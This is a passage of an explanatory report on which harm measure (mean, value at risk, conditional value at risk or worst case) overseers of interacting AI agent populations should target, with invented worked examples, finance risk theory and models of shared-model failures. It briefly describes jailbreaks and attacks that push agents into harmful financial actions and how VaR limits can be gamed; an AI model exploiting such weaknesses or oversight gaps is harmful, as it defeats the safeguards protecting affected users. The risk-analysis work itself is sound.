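# Average Harm, Tail Harm or the Worst Case: Choosing the Target for Oversight of Interacting AI Agents

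## The competing targets and a worked example

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Software prompts the model to plan a step, carries out the step through tools such as a browser or a payment system, feeds back the result, and repeats. When many agents run at once and affect one another, an overseer has to choose which measure of harm to reduce. The competing targets are the average harm across all possible outcomes, the average harm across the worst few per cent of outcomes, and the harm in the single worst outcome. The choice determines which safeguards an overseer with a limited budget buys, and a safeguard that does well on one target can do nothing for another.

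In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) traces the disagreement to two research cultures. Mainstream AI researchers report average performance, and in most of their fields a 99.9% success rate looks excellent. Safety researchers have to worry about the other 0.1%, because a single failure could outweigh all the successes.

### Populations, overseers and levers

A population is a set of AI agents that interact or share components, and that an overseer handles as one unit. Some authors call this a "fleet". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea, the multi-agent system, in which more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. The agents might be linked by a message, a call to another program, or a folder that both read and write. "Population" is slightly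 wider, because it also covers agents that only share components. For example, two customer-service agents at different banks may never communicate but still belong to the same population, because both run on the same underlying model and a faulty update to that model reaches both.

Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. However, the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted up to mid-2026 rarely connected agents across business functions deliberately, although coding agents do hand sub-tasks to worker agents, and office agents can end up interacting through a shared document or calendar.

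Testing agents one at a time does not show how a population of them will behave. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that errors acceptable in isolation could compound in a network of agents. Reid and colleagues add that a flaw in an agent's specification can recur identically in every copy of that agent.

The overseer may be the company that deploys the agents, the operator of a marketplace where several companies' agents meet, the developer of a common model, or a regulator. A lever is any measure the overseer can apply, such as review, audit, segmentation, or a ban on some action. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. Other measures, such as identity records, logs, and checks that the controls work, support both kinds.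 Who can use a lever depends on who governs the agents. A firm that runs every agent in a system can split the system into segments on its own authority, but nobody can do this on the open internet.

### One harm distribution, four summaries

A harm distribution lists the possible outcomes in a stated period, along with each outcome's harm and probability. The example used from here on, including its numbers, is invented.

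In this example, a million agents cause 10 million dollars of routine harm every year, such as wrong refunds, botched bookings and small data leaks. Each year there is also a 2% chance that a common failure, such as a faulty model update that reaches all the agents at once, adds another 200 million dollars. The total harm is therefore 10 million dollars in an ordinary year (98% probability) and 210 million in a failure year (2% probability).

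That shape is less artificial than it looks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a population of agents that have independent mishaps but all face one common shock. As the population grows, the independent mishaps average out to a constant, so the average harm per agent approaches one of two values, depending on whether the shock occurs.

**Mean harm** is the probability-weighted average of harm over all outcomes. If outcome i has harm xᵢ and probability pᵢ, then

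mean = Σ pᵢ xᵢ

which here comes to 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 210 = 14 million dollars. No actual year costs 14 million.

**Value at risk (VaR)** comes from finance. It requires a level, τ, which is the share of outcomes that the overseer counts as ordinary. VaR is the smallest amount that harm X stays at or below with probability at least τ:

VaR(τ) = min { x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ τ }

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gives 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual levels. At τ = 0.95, the example has a VaR of 10 million, because harm stays at 10 million in 98% of years and the definition requires only 95%. The harm in the failure year therefore does not affect the VaR.

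**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)**, also called expected shortfall, is the average harm over the worst 1 − τ of outcomes. One way to write it is as the average of VaR over every level from τ up to 1:

CVaR(τ) = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from τ to 1

At τ = 0.95, the tail is the worst 5% of years. Failure years make up two of those five percentage points and ordinary years make up the other three, so CVaR is (2 × 210 + 3 × 10) / 5 = 90 million.

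The three percentage points of ordinary years in the tail are easy to get wrong. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that CVaR is not, in general, the average of the outcomes above VaR, which would be 210 in the example. Averaging the outcomes at or above VaR is also wrong, because it includes every year and gives the plain mean, 14. The correct calculation includes only enough ordinary years to fill the 5% tail. This problem arises whenever a distribution consists of a few discrete scenarios, as it would for most overseers.

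**The worst case** is the largest harm in a stated set S of possible outcomes:

worst case = max { x : x in S }

The worst case in the example is 210 million dollars. Its formula contains no probabilities, so the result depends heavily on who writes the list of possible outcomes. If someone adds a year with two common failures, harm of 410 million dollars and a probability of one in a million, the worst case almost doubles, while the mean rises by 400 dollars and the 95% CVaR by 8,000.

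Nagaraj and Lee borrow from bank regulation the distinction between expected and unexpected harm. Expected harm is the mean, which an organisation can budget for. Unexpected harm is the difference between a high quantile and the mean. In this example, a budget of 14 million a year does not cover a year that costs 210 million.

### Harm of what kind, and per what

All of these figures are in dollars per population per year. Changing the unit, the population or the time period may change the answer, even if the agents behave the same.

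The first choice is the period over which harm is measured. If years are independent, a decade has an 18% chance of at least one common failure. The 95% VaR of a single year is 10 million, which doesn't include the failure, while the 95% VaR of the decade's total is 300 million, which covers ten routine years plus one failure. An overseer who reports yearly and one who reports by the decade could therefore use the same measure at the same level and disagree about whether the population has a tail problem.

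Measuring harm per agent is worse still, because it hides whether agents fail together. Spread over a million agents, the example comes to 10 dollars of routine harm each, plus a 2% chance of a further 200 dollars. A second population could have exactly those odds per agent but fail independently. About 20,000 of its agents would then fail every year, and its total harm would stay very close to 14 million dollars. The two populations have the same per-agent mean, VaR, CVaR and worst case. We can see only from the population totals that the first can lose 210 million dollars in a year.

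Another possible target is the probability that an agent takes at least one harmful action. Nagaraj and Lee write this probability over T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the probability of a harmful action at each step. If h is one in a thousand, which corresponds to Navaie's 99.9% success rate, an agent that takes a thousand steps has a 63% chance of at least one harmful action.

Aviation provides an example of a target with a stated unit. Navaie cites US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, under which designers aim to keep the probability of catastrophic failures below 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. Navaie does not propose copying this number for AI, which lacks the accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions needed to make it meaningful.

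Measuring harm in dollars is also a convenience. Nagaraj and Lee treat harm as a list of separate quantities, because one session with an agent may leak credentials, misdirect money and break a compliance rule, and no defensible exchange rate turns these into a single sum. Choosing a rate anyway hides a value judgement in a constant. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) would have an overseer consider a harm's urgency, which rises with how often it occurs and how fast it spreads, separately from its potential consequences, which depend on reach, duration and reversibility. A dollar total captures reach tolerably well but does poorly on harm that nobody can undo.

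### Three levers at the same price

Suppose the overseer of the invented population can afford one of three levers, all at equal cost.

- Lever A is spot checks. Reviewers inspect a sample of the agents' actions and halve routine harm, from 10 million to 5 million. The common failure is as likely and adds as much as before.
- Lever B is segmentation. The overseer divides the population into groups that do not receive the same update at the same time, so a common failure adds 50 million instead of 200 million.
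- Lever C is release testing. Engineers test each model update before the agents get it, which halves the probability of a common failure from 2% to 1%.

| Millions of dollars a year | Mean | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR | 99% VaR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lever | 14 | 10 | 90 | 210 | 210 |
| A: spot checks | 9 | 5 | 85 | 205 | 205 |
| B: segmentation | 11 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| C: release testing | 12 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 210 |

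An overseer who minimises mean harm chooses spot checks. One who minimises the 95% CVaR chooses segmentation, which lowers that figure from 90 to 30, while spot checks lower it only to 85. Segmentation is also the best choice for minimising worst-case harm. Release testing ranks first only under the 99% VaR, and for a reason that doesn't count much in its favour.

The reversal between A and B has a simple source. As long as the failure's probability p is no larger than 1 − τ, CVaR in this example equals

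routine harm + (p × added harm) / (1 − τ)

At τ = 0 the formula gives the mean. As τ rises, dividing by 1 − τ puts more weight on the failure, and at τ = 0.95 the weight is 20. Lever A gives 5 + 4/(1 − τ) and lever B gives 10 + 1/(1 − τ), so the two are equal at τ = 0.4. A is better below that level and B is better above it. At τ = 0.4 the average covers the worst 60% of years, which is too many to call a tail. B is better at any level in common use, so choosing between 95% and 99% would not change which lever is better here, but choosing between the mean and the tail would.

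That reassurance depends on the common failure having a 2% annual probability. If the failure is ten times rarer, at 0.2% a year, the crossing point moves to τ = 0.94. A now has the lower CVaR at the 90% level, 9 against 11 for B, while B has the lower CVaR at the 95% level, 12 against 13 for A. The overseer's choice of lever then depends on a convention about levels and on the probability of an event that may never have happened. Nagaraj and Lee call their parameters illustrative and leave estimating such quantities from real deployments as the central open problem.

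Lever C, release testing, exposes a weakness in two of the measures. It halves the chance of a 210-million-dollar year and saves 2 million dollars a year on average, but the worst case stays at 210 million. It would stay there even if testing cut the probability to one in a million. An overseer who looks only at the worst case has no reason to make a disaster rarer unless it can be made impossible, which in the example would lower the worst case to 10 million. Whether that is a defect depends on how far anyone can trust the probabilities.

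The 99% VaR errs the other way. Lever C raises the share of ordinary years from 98% to 99%, just enough to lower the 99% VaR from 210 to 10. Failure years are as bad as before, and the 99% CVaR stays at 210 because the worst 1% of years are all failure years. At a level of 99.1%, VaR under lever C would be 210 again. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, identify this sensitivity to small changes in the level as a problem with VaR when a distribution has jumps, and prove that expected shortfall changes continuously with the level. An overseer whose bonus or licence depended on the 99% VaR could buy release testing, report a 95% fall, and have no further reason to limit the damage when an update goes wrong.

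In experiments, too, rankings change with the measure. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) compares teams of agents that defend a simulated computer network. It counts an episode as catastrophic when the average alert level passes a threshold that corresponds to a coordinated compromise of several machines. The team trained under explicit constraints had no catastrophic episodes, but its average return (the score that training rewards, where higher is better) over the worst 10% of episodes was −9,694. The best unconstrained team on that tail measure scored −5,864, and 3.5% of its episodes were catastrophic. The ranking reverses partly because alert levels and returns are different quantities. The catastrophe rates are also rough. For two of the other unconstrained teams, they are based on one catastrophe in 100 episodes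 and three in 200.

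## Risk measures borrowed from finance

Banking has a long-running debate over whether to use VaR or CVaR. Banks adopted VaR in the 1990s because it summarized the risk of a whole portfolio in one number, and mathematicians soon began to ask what properties such a number should have. Their answers help an overseer of AI agents rule out some measures before collecting data on harm.

### Four axioms, and the one that VaR breaks

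*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) calls a risk measure "coherent" if it has all four of the properties the paper proposes. Here, ρ(X) denotes the measured risk of an uncertain harm X, with larger numbers worse.

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A population that never does more harm than another cannot have the higher risk.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m for any fixed amount m. Adding 5 million dollars of certain harm raises the risk by exactly 5 million.
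- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ ≥ 0. If every harm doubles, so does the risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). The risk of two deployments together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Mean harm, CVaR and the worst case are all coherent. VaR is not, because it lacks subadditivity.

Suppose a deployment loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95% VaR is 0, because it loses nothing in 96% of cases. If two such deployments fail independently, the probability that neither loses anything is 0.96², or 92.16%. That is less than 95%, so the VaR of the pair is 100, although each has a VaR of 0.

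CVaR behaves better. For a single deployment, the worst 5% of cases consists of 4 percentage points with a loss of 100 and 1 point with no loss, so the CVaR is 80. For the pair, both fail with probability 0.16% and exactly one fails with probability 7.68%. The worst 5% then consists of 0.16 points with a loss of 200 and 4.84 points with a loss of 100, so the pair's CVaR is 103.2, well below the separate CVaRs' sum of 160.

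| | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| One deployment | 0 | 80 |
| Two that fail independently | 100 | 103.2 |
| Two that always fail together | 0 | 160 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone overseeing agents that share a model. If the two deployments always fail together, they lose 200 with probability 4%, and the VaR drops back to 0. An overseer who minimised VaR would prefer this arrangement to one in which the deployments fail independently.

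Similar failures occur in more realistic settings. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) describes two bonds with a 95% VaR of 8.9 each but 27.8 together. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) constructs two independent losses with smooth distributions and a 99% VaR of 98 each but about 203 together. Tasche's losses are so heavy-tailed that their mean and CVaR are both infinite, so changing the measure would not help an overseer in that case.

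In practice, a regulator could cap the VaR of every deployment and still have no cap on the total. Tasche points out that a firm might also have an incentive to split in two. In the example, a company would report a VaR of 0 for each of its two independent deployments separately, but 100 for the two together.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, trace the failure to what VaR measures, which is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases. A more natural question is how large the loss is in those cases on average, which is what CVaR measures. They also give a short proof that CVaR is subadditive. In 100 simulated years of two groups of agents, the 95% CVaR of total harm is its average over the five years when it is highest. Neither group's average harm in those years can exceed its average over its own five worst years, so the CVaR of the total is at most the sum of the two groups'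 CVaRs.

An overseer can therefore use the sum of two companies' CVaRs as an upper bound on the CVaR of their combined losses, even if neither company knows how closely their agents' failures are linked. Tasche notes that the combined CVaR equals this bound when the two losses always rise and fall together, and that VaR has no comparably easy bound. Nagaraj and Lee consider the equality an advantage, because agents that fail together through a shared model then get no credit for diversification.

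### Why CVaR is easy to minimise

The definition of CVaR depends on VaR, which is awkward for an overseer who wants to adjust the levers until CVaR is as small as possible, because the VaR moves whenever a lever does. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed the difficulty by proving that CVaR is itself the result of a minimisation:

CVaR(τ) = min over c of { c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / (1 − τ) }

Here c is a trial threshold, E is the probability-weighted average, and max(X − c, 0) is the amount by which harm exceeds the threshold. The formula can be read as a choice of how much money to set aside. The overseer sets aside c dollars in advance and pays 1/(1 − τ) dollars for each dollar of harm above c, which is 20 dollars at the 95% level. Raising c by a dollar costs a dollar and saves, on average, 20 dollars times the probability that harm exceeds c. This is worthwhile while that probability is above 5%,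 so the search stops at the 95% VaR.

In the earlier example, harm is 10 million dollars in an ordinary year and 210 million in the 2% of years with a common failure. A threshold of 0 gives 280 million, and a threshold of 50 million gives 114 million. A threshold of 10 million gives 10 + 20 × 0.02 × 200 = 90 million, which is the minimum and equals the CVaR calculated from the definition.

The overseer can search over the lever settings and the threshold together, which also gives the VaR. If harm is a convex function of the lever settings, so is the expression in braces. Convexity means roughly that each further unit of a lever reduces harm by no more than the previous one did. A convex function has no false minima where a search algorithm could get stuck, whereas VaR calculated from scenarios can have many.

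The method also suits simulations. With q simulated scenarios, the expectation becomes an ordinary average, and each scenario k gets an extra variable uₖ, constrained to be at least 0 and at least Xₖ − c. The overseer then minimises c + Σ uₖ / (q(1 − τ)). When harm is linear in the lever settings, this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve at large scale. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, the abstract of a talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto, cites a problem with 1,000 financial instruments and 20,000 scenarios that a 700 MHz PC could solve in under a minute. The original proof assumed that the loss distribution has no jumps, but Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions made of separate scenarios, such as the one in the example.

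Safeguards for agents fit these assumptions less well than investments do. An investor can hold any fraction of a bond, but an overseer usually either permits an action or bans it. The value of one more partition between groups of agents may also depend on which partitions already exist. These choices are not convex, so a search can stop at a poor solution. With the formula, the overseer still doesn't have to recalculate VaR at every step.

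### CVaR as distrust of the probabilities

CVaR has a second form, the dual, which does not mention a tail at all. It is the largest average harm that a pessimist can produce by changing the probabilities, as long as no outcome becomes more than 1/(1 − τ) times as likely as before:

CVaR(τ) = max over q of Σ qᵢ xᵢ, where 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ / (1 − τ) and Σ qᵢ = 1

At the 95% level, the pessimist can multiply any probability by up to 20. In the example, this raises the probability of a failure year from 2% to 40% and leaves 60% for ordinary years. The average is then 0.4 × 210 + 0.6 × 10 = 90 million dollars, as before.

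| Level τ | Largest multiplier | Probability of a failure year after reweighting | CVaR, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4% | 18 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20% | 50 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40% | 90 |
| 0.975 | 40 | 80% | 170 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100% | 210 |

At τ = 0 the pessimist cannot change the weights, so CVaR equals the mean. As τ approaches 1, the cap on the multiplier disappears and all the weight can go to the worst outcome. The average, the tail and the worst case are therefore points on a single scale. The example reaches its worst case early, at τ = 0.98, because its worst outcome is fairly likely. If the overseer added a one-in-a-million year with two common failures, CVaR would not reach the new worst case until τ = 0.999999. An outcome with zero probability does not affect CVaR at any level, but an overseer can still put it on a worst-case list.

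The dual form shows that an argument over targets can be about how far to trust the probabilities, as well as how to weigh large harms. Two overseers might both minimise the 95% CVaR, one because large disasters seem disproportionately bad, and the other because they care only about average harm but think the probabilities might be wrong by a factor of 20.

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, address a related problem by bounding the true CVaR when the simulated probabilities may be wrong. Suppose that an overseer has only a simulation of the population, and that for any amount of harm, the simulated and true probabilities of staying at or below it differ by at most one percentage point. Then the true 95% CVaR is at most one-fifth of the largest possible harm plus four-fifths of the simulated average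 over the worst 4%. In the example, with 210 million as the largest possible harm, this bound is 0.2 × 210 + 0.8 × 110 = 130 million, compared with 90 million in the simulation. The CVaR would be exactly 130 million if the true probability of a common failure were 3% instead of 2%. If the discrepancy could be as large as five percentage points, the bound would be the largest possible harm, so the overseer would have only the worst case to rely on, even if CVaR were the official target.

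Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent measure can be written this way, as the worst average over some set of probability distributions. Convex measures, a broader class, subtract a penalty from each average so that less plausible distributions count for less. Nagaraj and Lee expect deliberate attacks to dominate the tail for AI agents. An attacker chooses the distribution, so they base its penalty on the effort the attacker would need to bring it about. The distribution that matters most is then the one that yields the most harm for the effort. In their simulation, this was a moderate push on every weakness at once rather than an extreme push on any single one.

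### Spectral and entropic measures

An overseer can combine levels by using a spectral measure, which is a weighted average of VaR over all levels from 0 to 1, with weights that never fall as the level rises. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) writes CVaR this way, with weight 0 below τ and 1/(1 − τ) above it, before using it as a safety constraint. Equal weights at every level give the mean. Half the mean plus half the 95% CVaR is also a spectral measure, and equals 52 million dollars in the example. Tasche proves that spectral measures, the worst case, and mixtures of the two are the only coherent measures that depend solely on the loss distribution and add up exactly for losses that rise and fall together.

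The entropic measure uses exponential weights instead:

entropic(θ) = (1/θ) × ln E[exp(θX)]

The parameter θ sets the aversion to large harms. The measure approaches the mean as θ shrinks towards 0 and the worst case as θ grows. With harm in millions of dollars, its value for the example population is 22 at θ = 0.01 and 132 at θ = 0.05. The measure is convex but not coherent, because doubling every harm can more than double the result.

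If harm has a heavy tail, with the probability of exceeding a given level falling only as a power of that level, the entropic measure's exponential weights make it infinite for every positive θ, and it cannot rank safeguards. Making the largest harmful actions impossible caps harm and makes the measure finite again. Prevention has this role in Nagaraj and Lee's continuous-time model.

### Dividing tail harm among members

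An overseer who knows the CVaR of a population will want to know which agents account for it. The standard answer is to take each member's average harm over the population's worst outcomes:

contribution of member i = average of Xᵢ over the worst 1 − τ of outcomes for the total

These contributions add up to the population's CVaR, and they can be very different from contributions to the mean. Suppose that customer-service agents in the example cause 9 million of the 10 million dollars of routine harm, but only 20 million of the 200 million that a common failure adds, and that coding agents cause the rest of both.

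| Millions of dollars a year | Mean | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agents | 9.4 | 17 |
| Coding agents | 4.6 | 73 |
| Population | 14 | 90 |

The customer-service agents account for two-thirds of the average harm but less than a fifth of the tail harm. An overseer who allocated reviewers by average harm would send most of them to the wrong group if the target were CVaR.

Tasche shows that a smooth and positively homogeneous risk measure is subadditive if and only if no member's contribution exceeds the risk it would have alone. Under a subadditive measure of this kind, the manager of one group therefore has no reason to complain that joining the others has raised its share.

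However, a member's contribution can differ from the amount by which the total would fall if the overseer removed that member. Each of the two independent deployments above has a stand-alone CVaR of 80 and contributes half of the pair's 103.2, or 51.6. Shutting one down lowers the total by 23.2, from 103.2 to 80. Tasche derives contributions from partial derivatives, so they describe the effect of small changes in a member's size.

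Contributions also assign harm to the agent where it occurs, which may not be where it began. A scheduling agent that does no damage itself contributes nothing to tail harm, even if its failure makes all the agents under it fail. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, offer a measure that would detect this agent's effect. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole system given that one member is in distress. Subtracting the system's VaR when that member is in its median state gives the increase associated with the member's distress. This difference would be large for the scheduling agent. Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a weak link across financial institutions between an institution's own VaR and this difference, so limits on each institution's own risk may miss the institutions that matter most to the system.

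Marginal expected shortfall works in the opposite direction, from the market's losses to the bank's. In *Measuring Systemic Risk*, Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) define it as a bank's average loss on the market's worst 5% of days. This is the contribution described above, per dollar of the bank's value. They found that marginal expected shortfall measured before the 2007–2009 financial crisis helped predict which firms lost the most value during it.

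Neither measure establishes cause, because a member and the system may be in distress at the same time only because both depend on the same faulty update. Both measures also rely on long records of daily market prices. Agent populations have no equivalent record, so an overseer would have to estimate the measures from simulations or from logs of near misses.

### Why bank regulators changed measure

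The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards that national regulators apply to international banks. For years, its rules used the 99% VaR to set the capital that banks hold against trading losses. In *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (2012), the Committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall (CVaR), mainly because VaR does not capture tail risk. It adopted expected shortfall at the 97.5% level in *Minimum Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (2016).

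The Committee chose the lower level of 97.5% to keep the overall severity about the same. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. For other distributions the two figures can differ much more. When the probability of exceeding a loss is inversely proportional to the square of the loss, expected shortfall is 26% higher than the VaR it replaces. In the agent example it is lower, at 170 million dollars against 210 million, because the 2.5% tail includes some ordinary years. An overseer who used the Basel level for agents would be relying on an equivalence that holds for normal losses, and harm from common failures is far from normally distributed.

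### Testing forecasts and gaming limits

The Basel change revived the objection that CVaR is harder to check against experience than VaR. Testing a 95% VaR mostly means counting how often harm exceeds it, which should be in about one period in 20. Testing a CVaR also means judging the sizes of those rare excesses.

Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, made the objection precise. A statistic is elicitable if some scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report its true value. Squared error does this for the mean, and a rule that penalises overestimates and underestimates at different rates does it for VaR. Gneiting showed that no scoring rule does it for CVaR.

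The example population shows why. Its 95% CVaR is 90 million dollars, the same as for a population that causes exactly 90 million every year. If a suitable scoring rule existed, reporting 90 would earn the best expected score for either one. If a coin toss decides which population runs, the expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores for the two populations, so 90 would still be the best report. But the harm is now 10 million with probability 49%, 90 million with probability 50%, and 210 million with probability 1%. Its 95% CVaR is (1 × 210 + 4 × 90) / 5 = 114 million, so the rule would give the best expected score to a wrong forecast.

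There are two good replies to the objection that CVaR is not elicitable on its own. Acerbi and Székely (2014), in *Back-testing Expected Shortfall*, argue that elicitability matters for ranking rival forecasts but is not needed to test a single one, and they provide tests for CVaR. Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, prove that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, so a tester can score forecasters who report both. Under the Basel Committee's compromise, banks calculate capital from expected shortfall (CVaR) but still test their models by counting losses beyond VaR. A trading desk loses permission to use its own model if its losses exceed the 99% VaR more than 12 times in a year, or the 97.5% VaR more than 30 times.

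The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on CVaR alone, and an overseer who compares forecasts of tail harm should ask for both VaR and CVaR. It is only a weak reason to prefer VaR for agents, because even counting how often harm exceeds VaR requires data. With annual totals, harm would exceed a correct 95% VaR about once in 20 years.

VaR has a worse problem when it is used as a limit that somebody has an incentive to meet. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, modelled an investor who is allowed only a small probability of falling below a set level of wealth. The investor's best plan is to insure against moderately bad outcomes and leave the very worst uninsured, because those cost the most to insure. When large losses come, they are larger than those of an investor with no limit. Basak and Shapiro found that a limit on the expected size of losses avoids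 this result.

A developer can also lower its VaR by changing how it releases agents, even if the change increases expected harm. Suppose a developer makes many small releases, and each year there is a 10% chance of a fault that costs 20 million dollars. The 95% VaR is 20 million. The developer then switches to one large release a year that reaches every agent at once. The yearly chance of a fault falls to 4%, but a fault now costs 200 million. The VaR falls to 0, while mean harm rises from 2 million to 8 million and the 95% CVaR rises from 20 million to 160 million. A VaR limit of 10 million would therefore allow only the large yearly release, even though it is the more dangerous schedule.

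A great deal of harm can lie just beyond the quantile. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a customer-operations agent under occasional attack and found a 99% VaR of 16,764 dollars per session. The 99.9% VaR was 373,084 dollars, about 22 times as much. Setting VaR limits at several levels helps, but only up to the highest level.

CVaR closes that gap, but it can still be gamed because it depends on the probabilities that someone assigns to rare events. If the operator of the example population reported the chance of a common failure as 0.2% instead of 2%, the 95% CVaR would fall from $90 million to $18 million, and it might take years to gather evidence that the reported figure was wrong.

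### What does not transfer

Banks usually use a risk measure to decide how much capital to hold. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) traces this theory back to Artzner and colleagues. Under translation invariance, each dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss, so ρ(X) is the amount of capital that brings the remaining risk down to zero.

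Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent of capital. The nearest thing is containment, such as human review, rollback, narrow permissions and kill switches. Unlike a bank's dollars, which can be used against any loss, these safeguards are not interchangeable, since spare reviewers cannot undo a transaction. Containment also has diminishing returns. In their simulation, the last unit reduced harm by only about a tenth as much as the first. Translation invariance therefore fails. They also drop positive homogeneity, because doubling a deployment can more than double its risk once the reviewers have no time left. This leaves a convex measure whose value is a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards instead of one number.

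An overseer can still use CVaR to compare levers, since a ranking does not depend on anyone holding a reserve. Deciding what to do about the remaining harm is harder. A bank with an expected shortfall of 90 million dollars can hold that amount in reserve and use it to cover the loss if it occurs. An operator could set aside the same sum against a leak of medical records, and the money might compensate the patients, but the records would stay public. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a buffer is the wrong protection against irreversible harm, and that the overseer has to make the harmful action impossible beforehand.

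## How shared models and contagion shape a population's harm

A population's harm distribution depends largely on how its agents' failures are connected. Nagaraj and Lee model shocks that hit every agent at once, failures that spread from one agent to the next, agents that respond to what other agents do, and responses that grow stronger under stress. Some of these connections raise the average and others fatten only the tail, so an intervention on the wrong one can use up the budget and barely change the measure of harm the overseer is targeting. As before, Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative.

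### A shock that reaches every agent

The faulty update in the opening example was a common shock, and a jailbreak that works on every copy of a model would be another. Suppose each agent's independent mishaps cause an average harm of μ, and a common shock with probability p adds M to every agent's harm.

In a large population, average harm per agent is then μ in an ordinary period and μ + M in a shock period. As long as p is no larger than 1 − τ, the formulas from the opening example give

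mean = M·p + μ

CVaR(τ) = M·p / (1 − τ) + μ

With M = 1, p = 0.03, μ = 0.15 and τ = 0.95, the mean is 0.18 and the CVaR is 0.75. Neither formula contains the number of agents, so a larger population is no safer. In a simulation with 2,048 agents, Nagaraj and Lee got a CVaR of 0.752.

If each agent still had a 3% chance of the extra harm but the agents failed independently, the mean and the CVaR of a very large population would both be 0.18. A common shock therefore raises the CVaR without changing the mean.

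The agents do not have to communicate for this to happen. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of hospital triage assistants that all run on one clinical model. The assistants can do little to compromise one another, but an update that makes the model misjudge urgency would harm all their patients in the same week.

A second simulation, of customer-operations agents under occasional attack, estimates the amount needed per agent to cover recoverable financial harm at the 99% level. For a single agent, the amount is 2,245 dollars. For 256 independent agents, it falls to 153 dollars each, and it approaches the expected loss of 59 dollars as more agents are added. For 256 agents that share a model, it levels off at 782 dollars each.

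That is about five times the independent figure but only 35% of the figure for a single agent. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, whether an attack affects an agent depends partly on a common factor and partly on chance specific to that agent, and the agent-specific part still averages out. They describe agents on a shared model as earning no diversification credit, but that would be true only if the agents always failed together.

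Testing the same agents one at a time misses the risk that they fail together. Nagaraj and Lee set limits on the harm from a single customer session, then worsened one assumption at a time. Multiplying the chance of a harmful action at each step by 1.5 pushed harm past almost every limit, while raising the correlation between agents from 0.55 to 0.80 pushed it past none. Correlation changes which sessions go wrong together but not the odds for any one session, so a test of single sessions cannot detect it, however many sessions it covers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this joint failure "monoculture collapse".

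An attack can also make failures both more common and more severe. In the simulation, an attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, cuts the recoverable share of the harm from 85% to 25%, and multiplies the agent's reach by 2.5. Multiplying the separate averages of these factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775. Attacks occur in 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1%. This link between frequency and severity raises the mean as well as the tail, whereas correlation between agents changes only the tail.

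### Splitting the population across models

The obvious remedy is to use more than one model. Suppose the overseer divides the population equally among several models, each with a 3% chance of a shock, and suppose for now that the shocks are independent.

| Number of models | Mean | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.15 |
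| 10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.15 |

With ten models, the CVaR falls by more than half. The mean does not change, because each agent is as likely to fail as before. The worst case does not change either, because all ten models could still fail in the same period, though the probability of that is less than one in a quadrillion. An overseer who minimised either the mean or the worst case would therefore have no reason to pay for a second model.

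VaR gets worse, as it did for the two independent deployments earlier, because the chance of at least one shock rises above 5%. The overseer has exchanged rare large failures for more frequent small ones, which helps if large failures are disproportionately bad but makes no difference if harm simply adds up.

### How far different models fail together

The table assumes that different models fail independently. Measurements of their ordinary errors suggest otherwise.

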